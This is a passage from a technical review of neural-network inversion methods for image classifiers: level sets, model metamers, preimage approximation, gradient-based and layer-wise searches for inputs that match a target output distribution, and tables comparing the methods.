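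Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, built a classifier that they could run backwards exactly. A typical building block of such a network splits its input into two halves, $a$ and $b$. It keeps $a$ and replaces $b$ with $b + h(a)$, where $h$ can be any function. Subtracting $h(a)$ recovers $b$, so no information is lost. The whole network has as many outputs as inputs. A fixed subset of the outputs serves as the logits, and the classifier ignores the rest, which the paper calls nuisance variables.

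An invertible network can produce an input with exactly the same logits as a given image, without a search. Joining that image's logits to another image's nuisance variables and running the network backwards gives such an input, because running the network forwards again returns the joined list. The nuisance variables also act as coordinates on the level set, since each choice of them gives exactly one input with the given logits.

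To invert the network to a chosen target $q$, one would run the same pass with the logits set to $\ln q_i$, plus any shared constant, and the nuisance variables taken from the reference input. The resulting input would produce exactly $q$, and finding it would require no training data. It would resemble the reference only in sharing its nuisance variables, and another input that produces $q$ might be closer in pixels. The method doesn't work for an ordinary classifier, which has no exact inverse.

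On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the constructed images looked like the source of the nuisance variables, but the network gave each the same 1,000 probabilities as the image that supplied the logits. The classifier was competitive for its time, with an error rate of 29.5% against 30.4% for ResNet-18, a standard network. The evidence is a set of sample images, some with coloured artefacts. There was no study with human judges, but the differences in content are large enough that its absence hardly matters.

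Jacobsen and colleagues also checked that invertibility wasn't the cause of the failure. For an ordinary ResNet-152, they adjusted images by gradient descent for 3,000 steps, minimising the squared difference between each image's 1,000 logits and those of another image. They found the same failure, although the logits now matched only approximately.

#### What people recognise

In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) tested model metamers on human participants. A model metamer is an input that produces nearly the same activations as a natural image or sound at a chosen stage of a network. The researchers made metamers by starting from white noise and using gradient descent to match the activations. In a network without feedback, inputs that match closely at one stage also match at every later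 stage, including the output.

A metamer counted as successful only if the model put it in the same class as the original. Its activations also had to be much closer to the original's, by three different measures, than those of random pairs of training examples were to each other. Participants then sorted the images into 16 categories. Feather and colleagues tested five standard vision models with 22 participants, and five models trained on larger datasets with 21.

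For all ten models, people recognised fewer metamers from later stages, and at the latest stages they did about as well as guessing. Many of these images looked like noise. The result was similar for two speech-recognition models, where 20 participants picked a word from 793 options. Changes to training or architecture made some metamers easier to recognise, but never as easy as natural images.

Whether other models recognised a metamer was a good predictor of whether people did. Much of what a network ignores therefore seems specific to that network, not something the task requires it to ignore. A later paper, *MAME*, adapts the search for metamers to people's feedback.

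Because the search starts from noise and gradient descent changes the input only as much as needed to match the activations, most of the noise can remain. The experiment therefore shows that noise-like matches exist and are easy to reach. Other matches, such as the images from the invertible network, look like ordinary photographs of the wrong class.

#### Moving from one image to another

Balasubramanian and colleagues connected such images by a path. Their method, level set traversal, starts at a source image, say a goose, and heads for a target image, say a Scottish terrier. At each step it does the following:

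1. Take the difference between the target image and the current one.
2. Remove the part of this difference that lies along the gradient of the goose loss, since that part would change the goose probability.
3. Move a fraction of the way along what remains.
4. Add a small correction that raises the goose probability, to make up for curvature.

The method stops if the probability falls too far below its starting value. In the goose example, the final image looks like the terrier to a person, but a ResNet-50 still classifies it as a goose with very high confidence.

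They repeated this for about 1,000 ImageNet photographs with five targets each. They also measured the source-class probability along the straight line from the source to each final image, and across triangles with the source and two final images as corners. DeiT-S is a vision transformer. Adversarial training uses deliberately perturbed images to make a model harder to fool.

| Model | Probability at source | Pixel error against target image | Average on straight line | Average in triangle |
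|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ResNet-50 | 0.99 | 0.008 | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 0.88 | 0.029 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| DeiT-S | 0.85 | 0.011 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| DeiT-S, adversarially trained | 0.76 | 0.046 | 0.73 | 0.59 |

If pixels run from 0 to 1, an error of 0.008 is about two of the 256 levels in an ordinary image file. With adversarial training, the final image could not resemble the target as closely. But for ResNet-50, the training also raised the average probability inside the triangles from 0.56 to 0.83, so the model was insensitive over a larger area.

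This evidence about output distributions is weaker than it first appears, because the method tracks only one class. For DeiT-S, that class's probability averages 0.85 at the source and 0.94 on the line, since the correction step pushes it up. Holding the first probability steady leaves little room for the others to change if the target is (0.99, 0.005, 0.005), but if it is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), half the probability can still move between the other two classes. A version for full distributions would remove the components along all $K-1$ rows of $J$, which for ImageNet means computing 999 gradients per step instead of one.

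The straight lines might not exist after that change either. Balasubramanian and colleagues argue that a line crossing $n$ flat regions can typically keep one output fixed in $D-n$ directions, because each region rules out one. Keeping the whole distribution over 1,000 classes fixed can rule out 999 directions per region. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the argument would then guarantee a shared direction only if the line crossed no more than about 150 regions.

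Inputs close to the reference can also look different from it and still produce the same output. Balasubramanian and colleagues describe an attack by Tramèr and colleagues (2020) on a digit classifier with a certified accuracy of 87% under changes of up to 0.4 per pixel. The attack altered the digits themselves while staying within that limit, and the classifier's agreement with people fell to 60%.

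The percentages in these experiments are for networks from 2023 or earlier. Newer image classifiers may well be insensitive to different input changes, but the same dimension count applies to them.

### Why training leaves these sets in place

Jacobsen and colleagues give an example with two classes of points in 100 dimensions, one on a sphere of radius 1 and the other on a sphere of radius 10. Suppose a classifier measures only the length of the first 99 coordinates. It can classify every test point correctly, because a single coordinate hardly ever makes up much of a point's length. But a large enough change to the ignored coordinate moves any point from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the output. Ordinary training can't correct this, because the classifier makes no errors on the data.

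Their digit classifier had a similar problem. When they trained a second classifier on only the nuisance variables, its test error was 0.34%, slightly lower than the 0.39% from the logits. The part of the signal that the original classifier ignored was enough to identify the digit.

To fix this, they trained the network against the second classifier to make the nuisance variables less useful for identifying digits. The second classifier's error rose to 27.7%, while the main classifier's stayed about the same, at 0.38%. Changing the nuisance variables now altered a digit's style but not which digit it was. This is an improvement, but the second classifier still identified about 72% of the digits, so the nuisance variables kept a good deal of information about the class. The level set has as many dimensions as before, but it contains different images.

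### Reconstructing an image from its logits

Logits can reveal a lot about the image that produced them, even when the level sets are this large. In *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers*, Teterwak, Zhang and colleagues (2021) reconstructed ImageNet photographs from their logits with considerable success.

One generator takes 1,000 logits and 120 random numbers and returns a 64 by 64 colour image. It was trained alongside a discriminator, a second network that learned to tell real images from generated ones and to judge whether an image fitted its logits. The reconstructions of new photographs generally kept the colours, textures and background, but they lost the left-right orientation, the exact positions of objects, and the number of objects of each kind. Changing the random numbers while keeping the logits fixed mostly changed these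 details.

An adversarially trained ResNet-152 gave better reconstructions than the ordinary version. Four people compared pairs of reconstructions for 64 images, and in 76.5% of cases they judged the one from the adversarially trained model closer to the original.

An image of this size has 12,288 values, so by the dimension count, fixing a 1,000-class distribution leaves 11,289 dimensions free. The reconstructions are consistent with this because the generator was trained on photographs and doesn't have to draw from the whole level set. The level set for a goose's logits may contain a goose, a subtly altered terrier and a vast number of noise patterns, but in the training photographs such logits came with geese, so the generator returns a goose.

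Suppose, for illustration, that natural photographs vary in only 200 independent ways. The 999 conditions would then usually be enough to single out one photograph, or a few similar ones, even though they leave over 11,000 dimensions open among all possible images. With ten classes there would be only nine conditions, and many natural photographs could share an output distribution. The same reasoning resolves an apparent conflict between the two papers. Jacobsen and colleagues conclude that logits carry only a small part of what matters to people across all possible inputs, while Teterwak and colleagues conclude that logits are rich in visual detail for photographs like those in the training set.

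However, the reconstructions don't reproduce the original output distributions. Teterwak and colleagues passed a sample of them back through the classifier. For photographs that the model had classified correctly, the reconstruction received the same class only 54% of the time with the adversarially trained model and 49.3% with the ordinary one. Since the most probable class often changed, the full distribution can't have matched. The method therefore fails the target condition, and it also fails the data-free condition because it needs the ImageNet training set.

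The reconstruction also starts from slightly more information than an output distribution contains. Softmax ignores a constant added to all the logits, so that constant can't be recovered from the probabilities. With the adversarially trained model, it changed the contrast and sharpness of the reconstruction.

### Describing the whole set

Each of these experiments finds individual inputs in a level set. Some researchers try to describe the preimage, the whole set of inputs that lead to a given set of outputs. Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues (2025) note in *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* that computing the preimage exactly is intractable in high dimensions, so their program, PREMAP2, bounds it between simpler shapes.

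PREMAP2 starts with a range for every input and works out the range of values that can reach each ReLU unit. If a unit's range $[l, u]$ is entirely positive or entirely negative, the unit is linear there. Otherwise PREMAP2 encloses its output between two straight lines:

$$\alpha z \;\le\; \max(z, 0) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

Combining these lines through the layers gives a linear lower bound and a linear upper bound on each network output. If the condition is that an output be at least zero, every input whose lower bound is at least zero meets it, and every input whose upper bound is below zero fails it. Both tests are linear inequalities in the input, so they define polytopes. To tighten the bounds, PREMAP2 picks a unit of uncertain sign, treats its "on" and "off" cases separately, and repeats the process.

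A target distribution with a tolerance in log-odds fits this format because it amounts to $2(K-1)$ linear inequalities on the logits. But the experiments mostly test whether the predicted class stays the same, and in those tests the preimage often fills nearly all of the input range. A narrow band around a chosen distribution would probably be much harder, because PREMAP2 estimates volumes from random samples (2,000 by default) and hardly any would land in the band. With a tolerance of zero, the preimage normally has zero volume.

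The image tests used 32 by 32 colour images and two kinds of network, one with three fully connected layers of 300 units and one with three convolutional layers. Only a patch of between 3 by 3 and 6 by 6 pixels could vary, so 27 to 108 of the 3,072 input values were free. On traffic signs, with ten minutes per problem, PREMAP2 found polytopes covering at least 90% of the preimage in 85% of cases for the fully connected network and 70% for the convolutional one. The previous version reached 50% and 36%. This is clear progress, but the method is still far from describing a level set over all the pixels of even a small photograph.

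The alternative is to design a model whose preimages have a simple formula. Hess and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Representation Learning for Exact Preimages*, do this with a model called TRIO, which returns a single number:

$$F(x) = \min_{r = 1, \dots, Q} \big[\beta_r + \phi_r(d_r(x))\big], \qquad d_r(x) = \sqrt{(x - c_r)^\top A_r (x - c_r)}.$$

Each of the $Q$ components has a centre $c_r$, a matrix $A_r$ that sets its shape, and a function $\phi_r$ that starts at zero and always increases. The minimum $F(x)$ is at most $t$ exactly when at least one component is at most $t$. Because $\phi_r$ always increases, component $r$ is at most $t$ exactly when $d_r(x) \le \phi_r^{-1}(t - \beta_r)$, which describes an ellipsoid. The inputs with $F(x) \le t$ are therefore a union of at most $Q$ ellipsoids, however complicated the functions $\phi_r$ are. Projecting a reference input onto each ellipsoid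 and keeping the closest result gives the nearest such input. With 128 components, this took about 14 milliseconds.

In a test with two inputs, TRIO produced its exact preimage in about 0.01 seconds. PREMAP2, applied to a conventional network of similar size, needed about 117 seconds to cover 80% of that network's preimage. Doubling PREMAP2's refinement budget roughly doubled the time but did not raise the coverage.

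For a two-class classifier, $F$ could be the log-odds, and the level set for a target would be the outer surface of the union. With $K > 2$ classes, the level set would be the points where $K-1$ such surfaces meet, and TRIO has no simple formula for those. TRIO also can't invert an existing classifier, because the simple preimages come from the model's design.

The largest test had five inputs, from a simulated power grid. Hess and Feuerriegel prove that TRIO can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region. But for functions of limited steepness, the error bound they prove shrinks only as $Q^{-1/D}$, where $Q$ is the number of components and $D$ is the number of inputs. Halving the error can take $2^D$ times as many components, or four times as many for two inputs and about $10^{236}$ times as many for a 28 by 28 image.

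## How is a matching input computed for a deep network?

No general formula gives the nearest matching input for a deep network, so most methods search for it in steps. Some adjust the input using derivatives of the output. Others start from the target distribution and work backwards, recovering each layer's input from its output.

### Gradient descent from the reference

The simplest search minimises the penalised objective, here with half the squared distance as the measure of dissimilarity:

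$$E(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\|x - x_0\|^2 + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, f(x)).$$

Research on counterfactual explanations commonly uses the same form, with a desired class in place of $q$. *Probabilistically Plausible Counterfactual Explanations with Normalizing Flows* (2024) attributes this unconstrained optimisation framing to earlier work.

Write $J_z$ for the Jacobian of the logits and $p$ for the current output distribution. The gradient is

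$$\nabla E(x) = (x - x_0) + \lambda\, J_z(x)^\top (p - q),$$

and each step subtracts a small multiple of it from the input. The search usually begins at the reference, where the first term is zero.

Backpropagation computes the second term without building $J_z$. For the photograph with output distribution $p$ = (0.665, 0.245, 0.090) over cat, dog and fox, and target $q$ = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the error at the logits is $p - q$ = (0.165, −0.055, −0.110), so the cat logit should fall relative to the other two. If a hidden unit feeds the three logits with weights (1, 0, −1), its error is 0.165 + 0.110 = 0.275, so lowering the unit would bring the output closer to the target. If it is a ReLU unit and is currently off, backpropagation replaces this error with zero. Backpropagation repeats these two steps, multiplying by the weights and then by the derivative of the activation, through each earlier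 layer until it reaches the pixels.

Squared error between probabilities is a worse choice than the divergence when the model starts out confident. Suppose there are two classes, and the model gives one of them a probability of 0.999 when the target is 0.5. The gradient with respect to that class's logit is 0.499 for the divergence but only about 0.001 for half the squared error, because the derivative of softmax is almost zero there.

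Deepdow, a Python library for training networks that divide money among assets, has a function that searches for an input for which a trained model outputs a chosen allocation. It takes the model, the target allocation and an initial input, and by default runs 100 steps with a learning rate of 0.1. A user can supply a reference as the initial input, but the function has no setting for a distance penalty.

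#### Choosing the penalty weight

At a stationary point the gradient is zero, so $x - x_0 = \lambda J_z^\top(q - p)$. As the weight $\lambda$ grows and the input approaches a match, $x - x_0$ approaches a fixed vector, so the remaining error $q - p$ typically shrinks in proportion to $1/\lambda$.

Starting with a large weight $\lambda$ makes the search unstable unless the steps are tiny, because the curvature of the objective grows with $\lambda$. A common remedy is to start with a small weight, search until the input settles, multiply the weight by a factor such as 2 or 10, and repeat from the last result. The early rounds keep the input near the reference, and the later ones bring the output closer to the target.

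The augmented Lagrangian method avoids the need for an ever larger weight. With $g(x)$ for the log-odds and $c$ for their target values, as before, it minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|x - x_0\|^2 + \mu^\top(g(x) - c) + \tfrac{\rho}{2}\|g(x) - c\|^2.$$

After each round, the search adds $\rho(g(x) - c)$ to the multipliers $\mu$. If the model still overshoots a target log-odds value, the corresponding multiplier increases and penalizes the overshoot more in the next round. This allows the search to reach an exact match with a finite $\rho$.

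### Where the search gets stuck

The divergence is a convex function of the logits, but the logits of a deep network aren't linear in the input. The combined objective can therefore have local minima far from any match. Consider a two-class ReLU network with one input and the log-odds

$$g(x) = \max(-x, 0) - 2\max(-x - 0.5,\, 0) + 2\max(x - 1,\, 0).$$

The target (0.731, 0.269) requires log-odds of 1, which only $x = 1.5$ produces. From a reference of −0.1, the log-odds rise to the left, so gradient descent moves left. It gets stuck at $x = -0.5$, where the log-odds peak at 0.5 and the output is about (0.622, 0.378). Raising $\lambda$ doesn't help. From a reference of 0.5, the search never moves, because all three units are off and the gradient is zero.

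Yu and Gao (2024), in *Activation-Descent Regularization for Input Optimization of ReLU Networks*, trace such failures to changes in which ReLUs are on or off. The gradient is accurate only within the current linear region, where this on-off pattern stays fixed. In a large network these regions are small, so even a short step can cross into one with a quite different gradient. Very small steps avoid this problem but can trap the search at a local optimum.

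Their remedy gives each ReLU unit an extra variable between 0 and 1 that represents how far it is switched on. A smooth function of this variable replaces the hard switch, so the search can estimate the effect of changing a unit's state. A penalty then pulls the variables and the input into agreement, so that units marked as on are on for that input. The method improved on standard gradient methods in tests on adversarial attacks, image reconstruction with generative models and reinforcement learning. None of those tasks had a target distribution, but the method accepts any objective computed from the network's output, so the divergence could serve as the objective.

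The method in *An Outer-approximation Guided Optimization Approach for Constrained Neural Network Inverse Problems* (2020) also uses information from outside the current region. It combines gradients from neighbouring regions to choose a direction, then uses the convex structure around a local optimum to finish the search. With limits on the allowed inputs, it outperformed projected gradient descent on a material-design problem and on randomly generated networks. It is closer to solving the full problem because it aims for a chosen output, but it finds only a local optimum.

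A third approach is to learn a loss landscape on which gradient descent works efficiently. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2023) do this in *Landscape Learning for Neural Network Inversion*, and they report large speed-ups. The extra learning stage makes more sense for inverting the same network many times than for a single photograph.

The simplest safeguard is to restart from several points near the reference and keep the closest match. In the example above, this would work only if one of those points were beyond $x = 1$.

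### Repeated linear approximation

Gradient descent uses one combined error for all the classes. A faster method uses the whole Jacobian $J$ of the log-odds to handle every class's equation at once. Around the current input $x_k$,

$$g(x) \approx g(x_k) + J_k(x - x_k).$$

Setting the right side equal to $c$ gives linear equations, and the closed form for linear classifiers then gives the solution nearest the reference:

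$$x_{k+1} = x_0 + J_k^+\big(c - g(x_k) + J_k(x_k - x_0)\big).$$

The method recomputes $J$ at the new input and repeats. Rearranging the formula shows what each step does:

$$x_{k+1} = x_k + J_k^+\big(c - g(x_k)\big) + (I - J_k^+J_k)(x_0 - x_k).$$

The first correction moves towards the target. The second moves back towards the reference, but only along the null space of $J_k$, so it doesn't affect the output to first order.

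Levenberg-Marquardt, a standard algorithm for nonlinear equations, lacks the second correction. Its step is

$$v = J_k^\top(J_kJ_k^\top + \mu I)^{-1}\big(c - g(x_k)\big),$$

where $\mu$ is now a single damping number. When a step makes the match worse, the algorithm rejects it and raises $\mu$, which gives a shorter and more cautious step. When a step succeeds, it lowers $\mu$. The damping limits the distance from the current input, not from the reference. To keep the result near the reference, one can add the differences $x - x_0$, suitably weighted, to the list of errors that the algorithm minimises.

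Suppose a two-class model has log-odds $x_1^2 + x_2$, the reference is (1, 0), and the target is (0.5, 0.5). The reference has log-odds of 1, and the target needs 0. Both methods first move to (0.6, −0.2), if Levenberg-Marquardt uses no damping. From there they separate:

| Method | Final input | Distance from reference |
|---|---|---:|
| Levenberg-Marquardt without damping | (0.518, −0.269) | 0.552 |
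| Repeated nearest-point step | (0.590, −0.348) | 0.538 |

Both results match the target, and the second is the nearest match. The gap is small here because the search started at the reference. It can be much larger in an image with hundreds of free dimensions, especially when the search starts from a random point.

The nearest-point step can fail to converge. From the reference (1, 1), full steps end up alternating between points whose first coordinates are about 0.11 and 0.75. Near the solution, each step multiplies the error by roughly the distance to the reference times the curvature of the level set. That product is about 1.58 here, so the error grows. With half steps, the search converges to (0.313, −0.098). In a ReLU network, the linear equations are exact within a flat region, so one full step finds a match if it stays in that region.

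Each iteration requires $K-1$ backward passes, one for each row of $J$, and solving a system with $K-1$ unknowns. A digit classifier needs nine passes per iteration, which is worthwhile if a handful of iterations replaces hundreds of gradient steps. A 1,000-class model needs 999, so gradient descent is often the better choice, at least until the input is close to a match.

### Working backwards from the target

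Pattichis and colleagues describe a forward and a backward search. The forward search starts from a random input and adjusts it with a root-finding algorithm, using derivatives with respect to the input, until the network produces the chosen distribution. It works with any differentiable architecture. In their experiments, they used Levenberg-Marquardt with up to 30 iterations.

The backward method applies only to networks built from linear layers, invertible activation functions and a final softmax. It proceeds as follows:

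1. Take the logarithms of the target probabilities and subtract their average. This inverts softmax up to an added constant.
2. Apply the inverse of the last activation function to these values. If the result becomes too large, stop with an error.
3. Subtract the layer's biases and multiply by the pseudoinverse of its weight matrix.
4. Add a random vector from the null space of the weight matrix.
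5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for each earlier layer until the calculation reaches the input.
6. Run the resulting input forwards through the network, and return an error if it doesn't produce the target.

The pseudoinverse in step 3 divides by the weight matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches its input along different directions, so a tiny singular value turns a small error into a large one. Pattichis and colleagues suggest setting a limit, such as 100, on the ratio between the largest and smallest singular values, and replacing the reciprocals of any values too small to meet it with zero. The result is more stable but only approximates the inverse, which is one reason for the check at the end.

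The experiments tested the methods on MNIST digits. The fully connected networks used the SELU activation after every linear layer, including the last. The standard deviation of the null-space noise was set to 0.1. The two vision transformers were ViT-tiny and DINOv3-Base, both fine-tuned on the digits.

| Network | Method | Validation accuracy | Generated images |
|---|---|---:|---|
| 1 linear layer | backward | 91.5% | Some resemblance to digits |
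| 2 linear layers | backward | 95.4% | Noise-like |
| 6 linear layers | backward | 96.9% | Noise-like |
| ViT-tiny | forward | 95.7% | Noise-like |
| DINOv3-Base | forward | 99.8% | Noise-like, more so than ViT-tiny |

Every image shown received a probability of at least 0.9 for the intended digit and at most 0.1 for each of the others. Both algorithms accept any positive target, but these results cover only near-certain ones. They also provide little evidence of precision, since an output of (0.9, 0.1, 0, …) and one of 0.99 with the remainder spread evenly would both meet these bounds. Finding an input that produces 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for three chosen digits would be a more direct test.

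Pattichis and colleagues conclude that the images become more random as networks become more complex, and relate this to the higher variance of complex statistical models. The experiment is weak evidence for that explanation because, as with model metamers, some of the noise comes from the search. The forward method starts from random pixels, the backward method deliberately adds random vectors, and neither uses a reference input to pull the result towards a recognisable digit. The images still show that high-scoring, meaningless inputs are easy to find. Zhou and colleagues describe the same outcome for early privacy attacks that searched over the input pixels of deep models.

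#### Adding a reference to the backward method

A small change would make the backward method use a reference. Run the reference forwards and save its value $h^0_{i-1}$ at the input to each layer. If $v_i$ is the value that layer $i$ must produce before its activation function, replace steps 3 and 4 with

$$h_{i-1} = h^0_{i-1} + W_i^+\big(v_i - b_i - W_i h^0_{i-1}\big).$$

This is the linear nearest-point formula applied to one layer. It keeps the reference's null-space component instead of drawing a random one. The result is as close as possible to the reference at each layer, given the values chosen for the layer above, but it may not be the nearest input in pixel space. A few nearest-point steps on the whole network could then shorten the distance.

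### Does the backward method find every match?

Pattichis and colleagues state that their backward method generates all possible inputs for a given distribution, which is a much stronger goal than usual. According to *The inverse problem for neural networks* (2023), typical approaches for image classifiers map back to one particular input without computing the actual inverse.

The claim would hold if the method fully reversed every step. When any matching input passes forwards through the network, the input to each linear layer equals the pseudoinverse solution plus some null-space vector, so choosing the right null-space vectors would recover the matching input exactly. However, the published algorithm does not fully reverse the computation in several places.

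The softmax step uses only logits that average zero, although adding the same constant to every logit leaves the output distribution unchanged. The method therefore finds only part of the level set. In a network whose layers narrow steadily from 784 inputs to 10 logits, the null spaces have 774 dimensions in total, while the level set normally has 775 because the constant can also vary.

Fixing the average logit at zero can also make the method fail on an attainable target. SELU never returns a value below about −1.758. For cat, dog and fox, the target (0.4995, 0.4995, 0.001) gives zero-average logits of about (2.07, 2.07, −4.14), and SELU cannot output the last one. Adding 3 to every logit gives (5.07, 5.07, −1.14), all within SELU's range. Searching over the added constant would fix this in the last layer.

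Hidden layers are harder to fix because the pseudoinverse and the random vector can produce values below SELU's lower limit. A single unit below −1.758 leaves the next inverse undefined. The inverse is also unstable just above the limit. It is about −3.4 at −1.70 and about −5.4 at −1.75. Leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative values without setting them to zero, has no such limit. With ordinary ReLU, an output of zero could come from any negative number. Pattichis and colleagues plan to use linear programming for that case.

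Truncating singular values loses further matches. If the method ignores one weak direction of a weight matrix, the truncated pseudoinverse returns nothing along that direction, and the null space of the original matrix doesn't contain it either. Every value the method generates for that layer therefore has a zero component along that direction, while most real matches have a nonzero one.

Even without these problems, random draws with a fixed spread would concentrate in one part of the level set. The method can generate varied matches for suitable networks, but it would find all of them only if the activations were unbounded and invertible, there was no truncation, and it tried every possible logit constant and null-space vector.

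### Optimising one layer at a time

When layers have no exact inverse, a backward search can still use optimisation in place of each inverse. Dong, Yin and colleagues (2021) used a divide-and-conquer version of this search in *Deep Neural Networks are Surprisingly Reversible* to recover an input from a network's internal representation. This is easier than inverting an output distribution, because an internal representation usually contains far more information than a list of class probabilities.

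*Model Inversion with Layer-Specific Modeling and Alignment for Data-Free Continual Learning* presents Per-layer Model Inversion (PMI), which uses a layer-wise search to speed up ordinary gradient descent. PMI was designed for continual learning, in which a model learns new classes without forgetting old ones. It generates substitutes for the old training images, and the model trains on them alongside the new data.

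PMI starts at the top of the network with a desired feature vector. It gives the last block a random input and adjusts that input by gradient descent until the block's output is close to the vector. The adjusted input becomes the target for the block below, and the process repeats down to the image. PMI treats each transformer block or residual block as one layer.

At each layer, the loss has two parts. The first is the mean squared error between the layer's output and its target. The second compares the mean and standard deviation of the layer's synthetic inputs with stored values from real data, treating both sets of inputs as normally distributed. Small errors can accumulate from layer to layer, so PMI finishes with gradient descent through the whole model.

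PMI saves computation by starting full-model inversion from the layer-wise result instead of a random input. For CLIP, a large model trained on images and text, PMI used 200 layer-wise steps and 600 full-model steps, whereas full-model inversion from a random start used 3,400. A layer-wise step passes through only one block, so even 200 steps on every block take about as much computation as 200 passes through the full model. By this count, PMI needed roughly a quarter as many steps.

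On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the final accuracy after continual learning was 79.40% without synthetic images and 79.57% with full-model inversion. Better-chosen feature targets raised it to 80.53%, and adding PMI raised it to 81.06%, so the shorter search didn't make the images less useful. But accuracy after retraining doesn't measure how closely any image matches a chosen distribution.

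PMI also doesn't use the reference, and besides the trained weights it needs stored layer statistics, a model of each class's features, and a small network trained on real features. To adapt it to the problem here, one could set a target distribution with cross-entropy at the final layer, start each layer from the reference's activations, and omit the layer statistics. Whether the method would still give the same savings with these changes is untested.

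### Solving for all layers together

A layer-by-layer search fixes each hidden value before checking whether the earlier layers can produce it. A constrained formulation avoids this by treating the input and all the hidden values as separate variables and adjusting them together. During the search, the hidden values can differ from those the current input would produce, but they must match by the end.

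One alternative to gradient descent is to encode the network as a logical formula of true-or-false variables, then use a program called a SAT solver to search for values that make the formula true. *Network Inversion and Its Applications* (2024) describes this method in its review of earlier work.

Wang and Benning (2023), in *A Lifted Bregman Formulation for the Inversion of Deep Neural Networks*, use a penalty designed for each activation function. With the reference and the target distribution added, their objective would be

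$$\min_{x,\,h_1,\dots,h_{L-1}} \tfrac{1}{2}\|x - x_0\|^2 + \rho\sum_{l=1}^{L-1} B_l(h_l,\, W_l h_{l-1} + b_l) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, \mathrm{softmax}(W_L h_{L-1} + b_L)\big),$$

where $h_0 = x$. For one ReLU unit with output variable $u \ge 0$ and incoming value $v$, the penalty is

$$B(u, v) = \tfrac{1}{2}u^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\max(v, 0)^2 - uv.$$

$B$ is zero exactly when $u = \max(v, 0)$. Suppose the later layers need $u = 1$ but the incoming value is $v = -3$. An ordinary squared penalty, $\frac{1}{2}(u - \max(v,0))^2$, has zero slope in $v$ because the unit is off. But the slope of $B$ in $v$ is $\max(v, 0) - u = -1$, so gradient descent raises $v$ towards the point where the unit switches on. This removes one cause of the stalled searches described earlier.

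*A Unified Framework for Lifted Training and Inversion Approaches* (2025) includes softmax among the functions that fit this construction. Working out the formula for softmax gives $\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)$ as the penalty, with slope $p - q$, so the usual divergence is the natural choice for the last layer. Updating $h_{L-1}$ with everything else fixed means solving a convex problem much like the penalised one for linear softmax classifiers. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada note that inverse classification also arises as a step in the method of auxiliary coordinates, which uses separate hidden variables to train networks.

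Each of these updates solves a convex problem, but the joint problem isn't convex, so it may still have local minima. Wang and Benning prove convergence only for a single layer. As the error in the given output shrinks to zero, their answer approaches the true solution if that solution meets certain conditions. When the regulariser is half the squared distance to a reference, one condition is that the solution minus the reference is a weighted sum of the layer's weight rows. The nearest match for a linear classifier has the same property.

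The proof extends to a sequence of single-layer problems if one can bound the error at every hidden layer, which Wang and Benning call "a rather unrealistic assumption". The 2025 review lists convergence for several layers as an open question. A small mismatch at each layer can add up to a large error in the output distribution, so one should check the final input by running it through the original network.

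### Choosing a method

The method of Alkhouri and colleagues addresses all three conditions directly. It uses gradient descent to minimize two losses, one for the distance from the reference and another for the divergence from the target distribution. It adjusts the weights of an untrained generator instead of the pixels.

*Sampling Prediction-Matching Examples in Neural Networks* (2020) also accepts arbitrary target distributions, such as equal confidence in every class. But it samples from a model of the data, so it isn't strictly data-free.

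For a network with few classes, it is sensible to start gradient descent at the reference and finish with damped nearest-point steps. The first stage needs only backward passes, which take little compute, and the second can bring the output within a tight tolerance of the target while reducing the input's distance from the reference. The backward method of Pattichis and colleagues suits someone who wants many different matches from a small invertible network and doesn't need a reference.

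| Method | Access needed | Target | Closeness to reference | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalised gradient descent | Weights | Any positive distribution, approximately | Distance penalty | One backward pass per step, often hundreds of steps |
| Repeated nearest-point step | Weights | Any attainable positive distribution, if the search converges | Nearest match locally | $K-1$ backward passes per step |
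| Alkhouri and colleagues | Weights and an untrained generator | Any distribution, within a tolerance | Explicit bound | 17 to 22 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, for label targets |
| Pattichis and colleagues, forward | Weights | Any positive distribution; tests near-certain | None | Up to 30 Levenberg-Marquardt iterations |
| Pattichis and colleagues, backward | Weights of a network with invertible activations | Any positive distribution; tests near-certain | None | One pseudoinverse per layer |
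| PMI | Weights, plus statistics and features from real data | Class features | None | 200 layer-wise and 600 full-model steps for CLIP |
| Wang and Benning | Weights of a network with suitable activations | A given network output | Possible through the regulariser | Extra variables for every hidden layer |
| *Sampling Prediction-Matching Examples in Neural Networks* | Weights and a model of the data | Any distribution | None | Repeated sampling |

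## How can the result look natural when no training data is available?

An input that produces the chosen output can be so close to the reference that a person would notice no change, because the smallest change that works is usually a slight adjustment spread over all the pixels. To produce a visible, meaningful change, a method needs a prior, which can come from general facts about images or from the classifier itself.

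### Why the nearest match is rarely meaningful

Suppose a two-class model gives a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels a probability of 0.95 for the first class, and moving any single pixel value from 0 to 1 changes the log-odds by only 0.01. If each of the photograph's 150,528 values moves by one level out of 256 in the direction that lowers the log-odds, the change is invisible to a viewer, but the log-odds fall by about 5.9 and the probability drops to 0.05.

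This invisible change has a Euclidean length of about 1.5. Redrawing a mouth might change a patch of 50 by 50 pixels by 0.3 in each colour, which gives a length of about 26. A search that minimises Euclidean distance will therefore produce the invisible change rather than a redrawn mouth.

*Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) describes a long dispute over whether counterfactual explanations differ from adversarial examples, since the same optimisation problem produces both. Generative models can produce realistic images that still fool a classifier, so requiring realism doesn't exclude adversarial examples, as one early answer to the dispute assumed. Zaher and colleagues argue that the choice of distance measure matters more than requiring realism, and that a measure that penalises brittle, scattered changes can lead the search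 to meaningful ones.

### Smooth images and similar activations

A prior usually enters the penalised problem as a third term:

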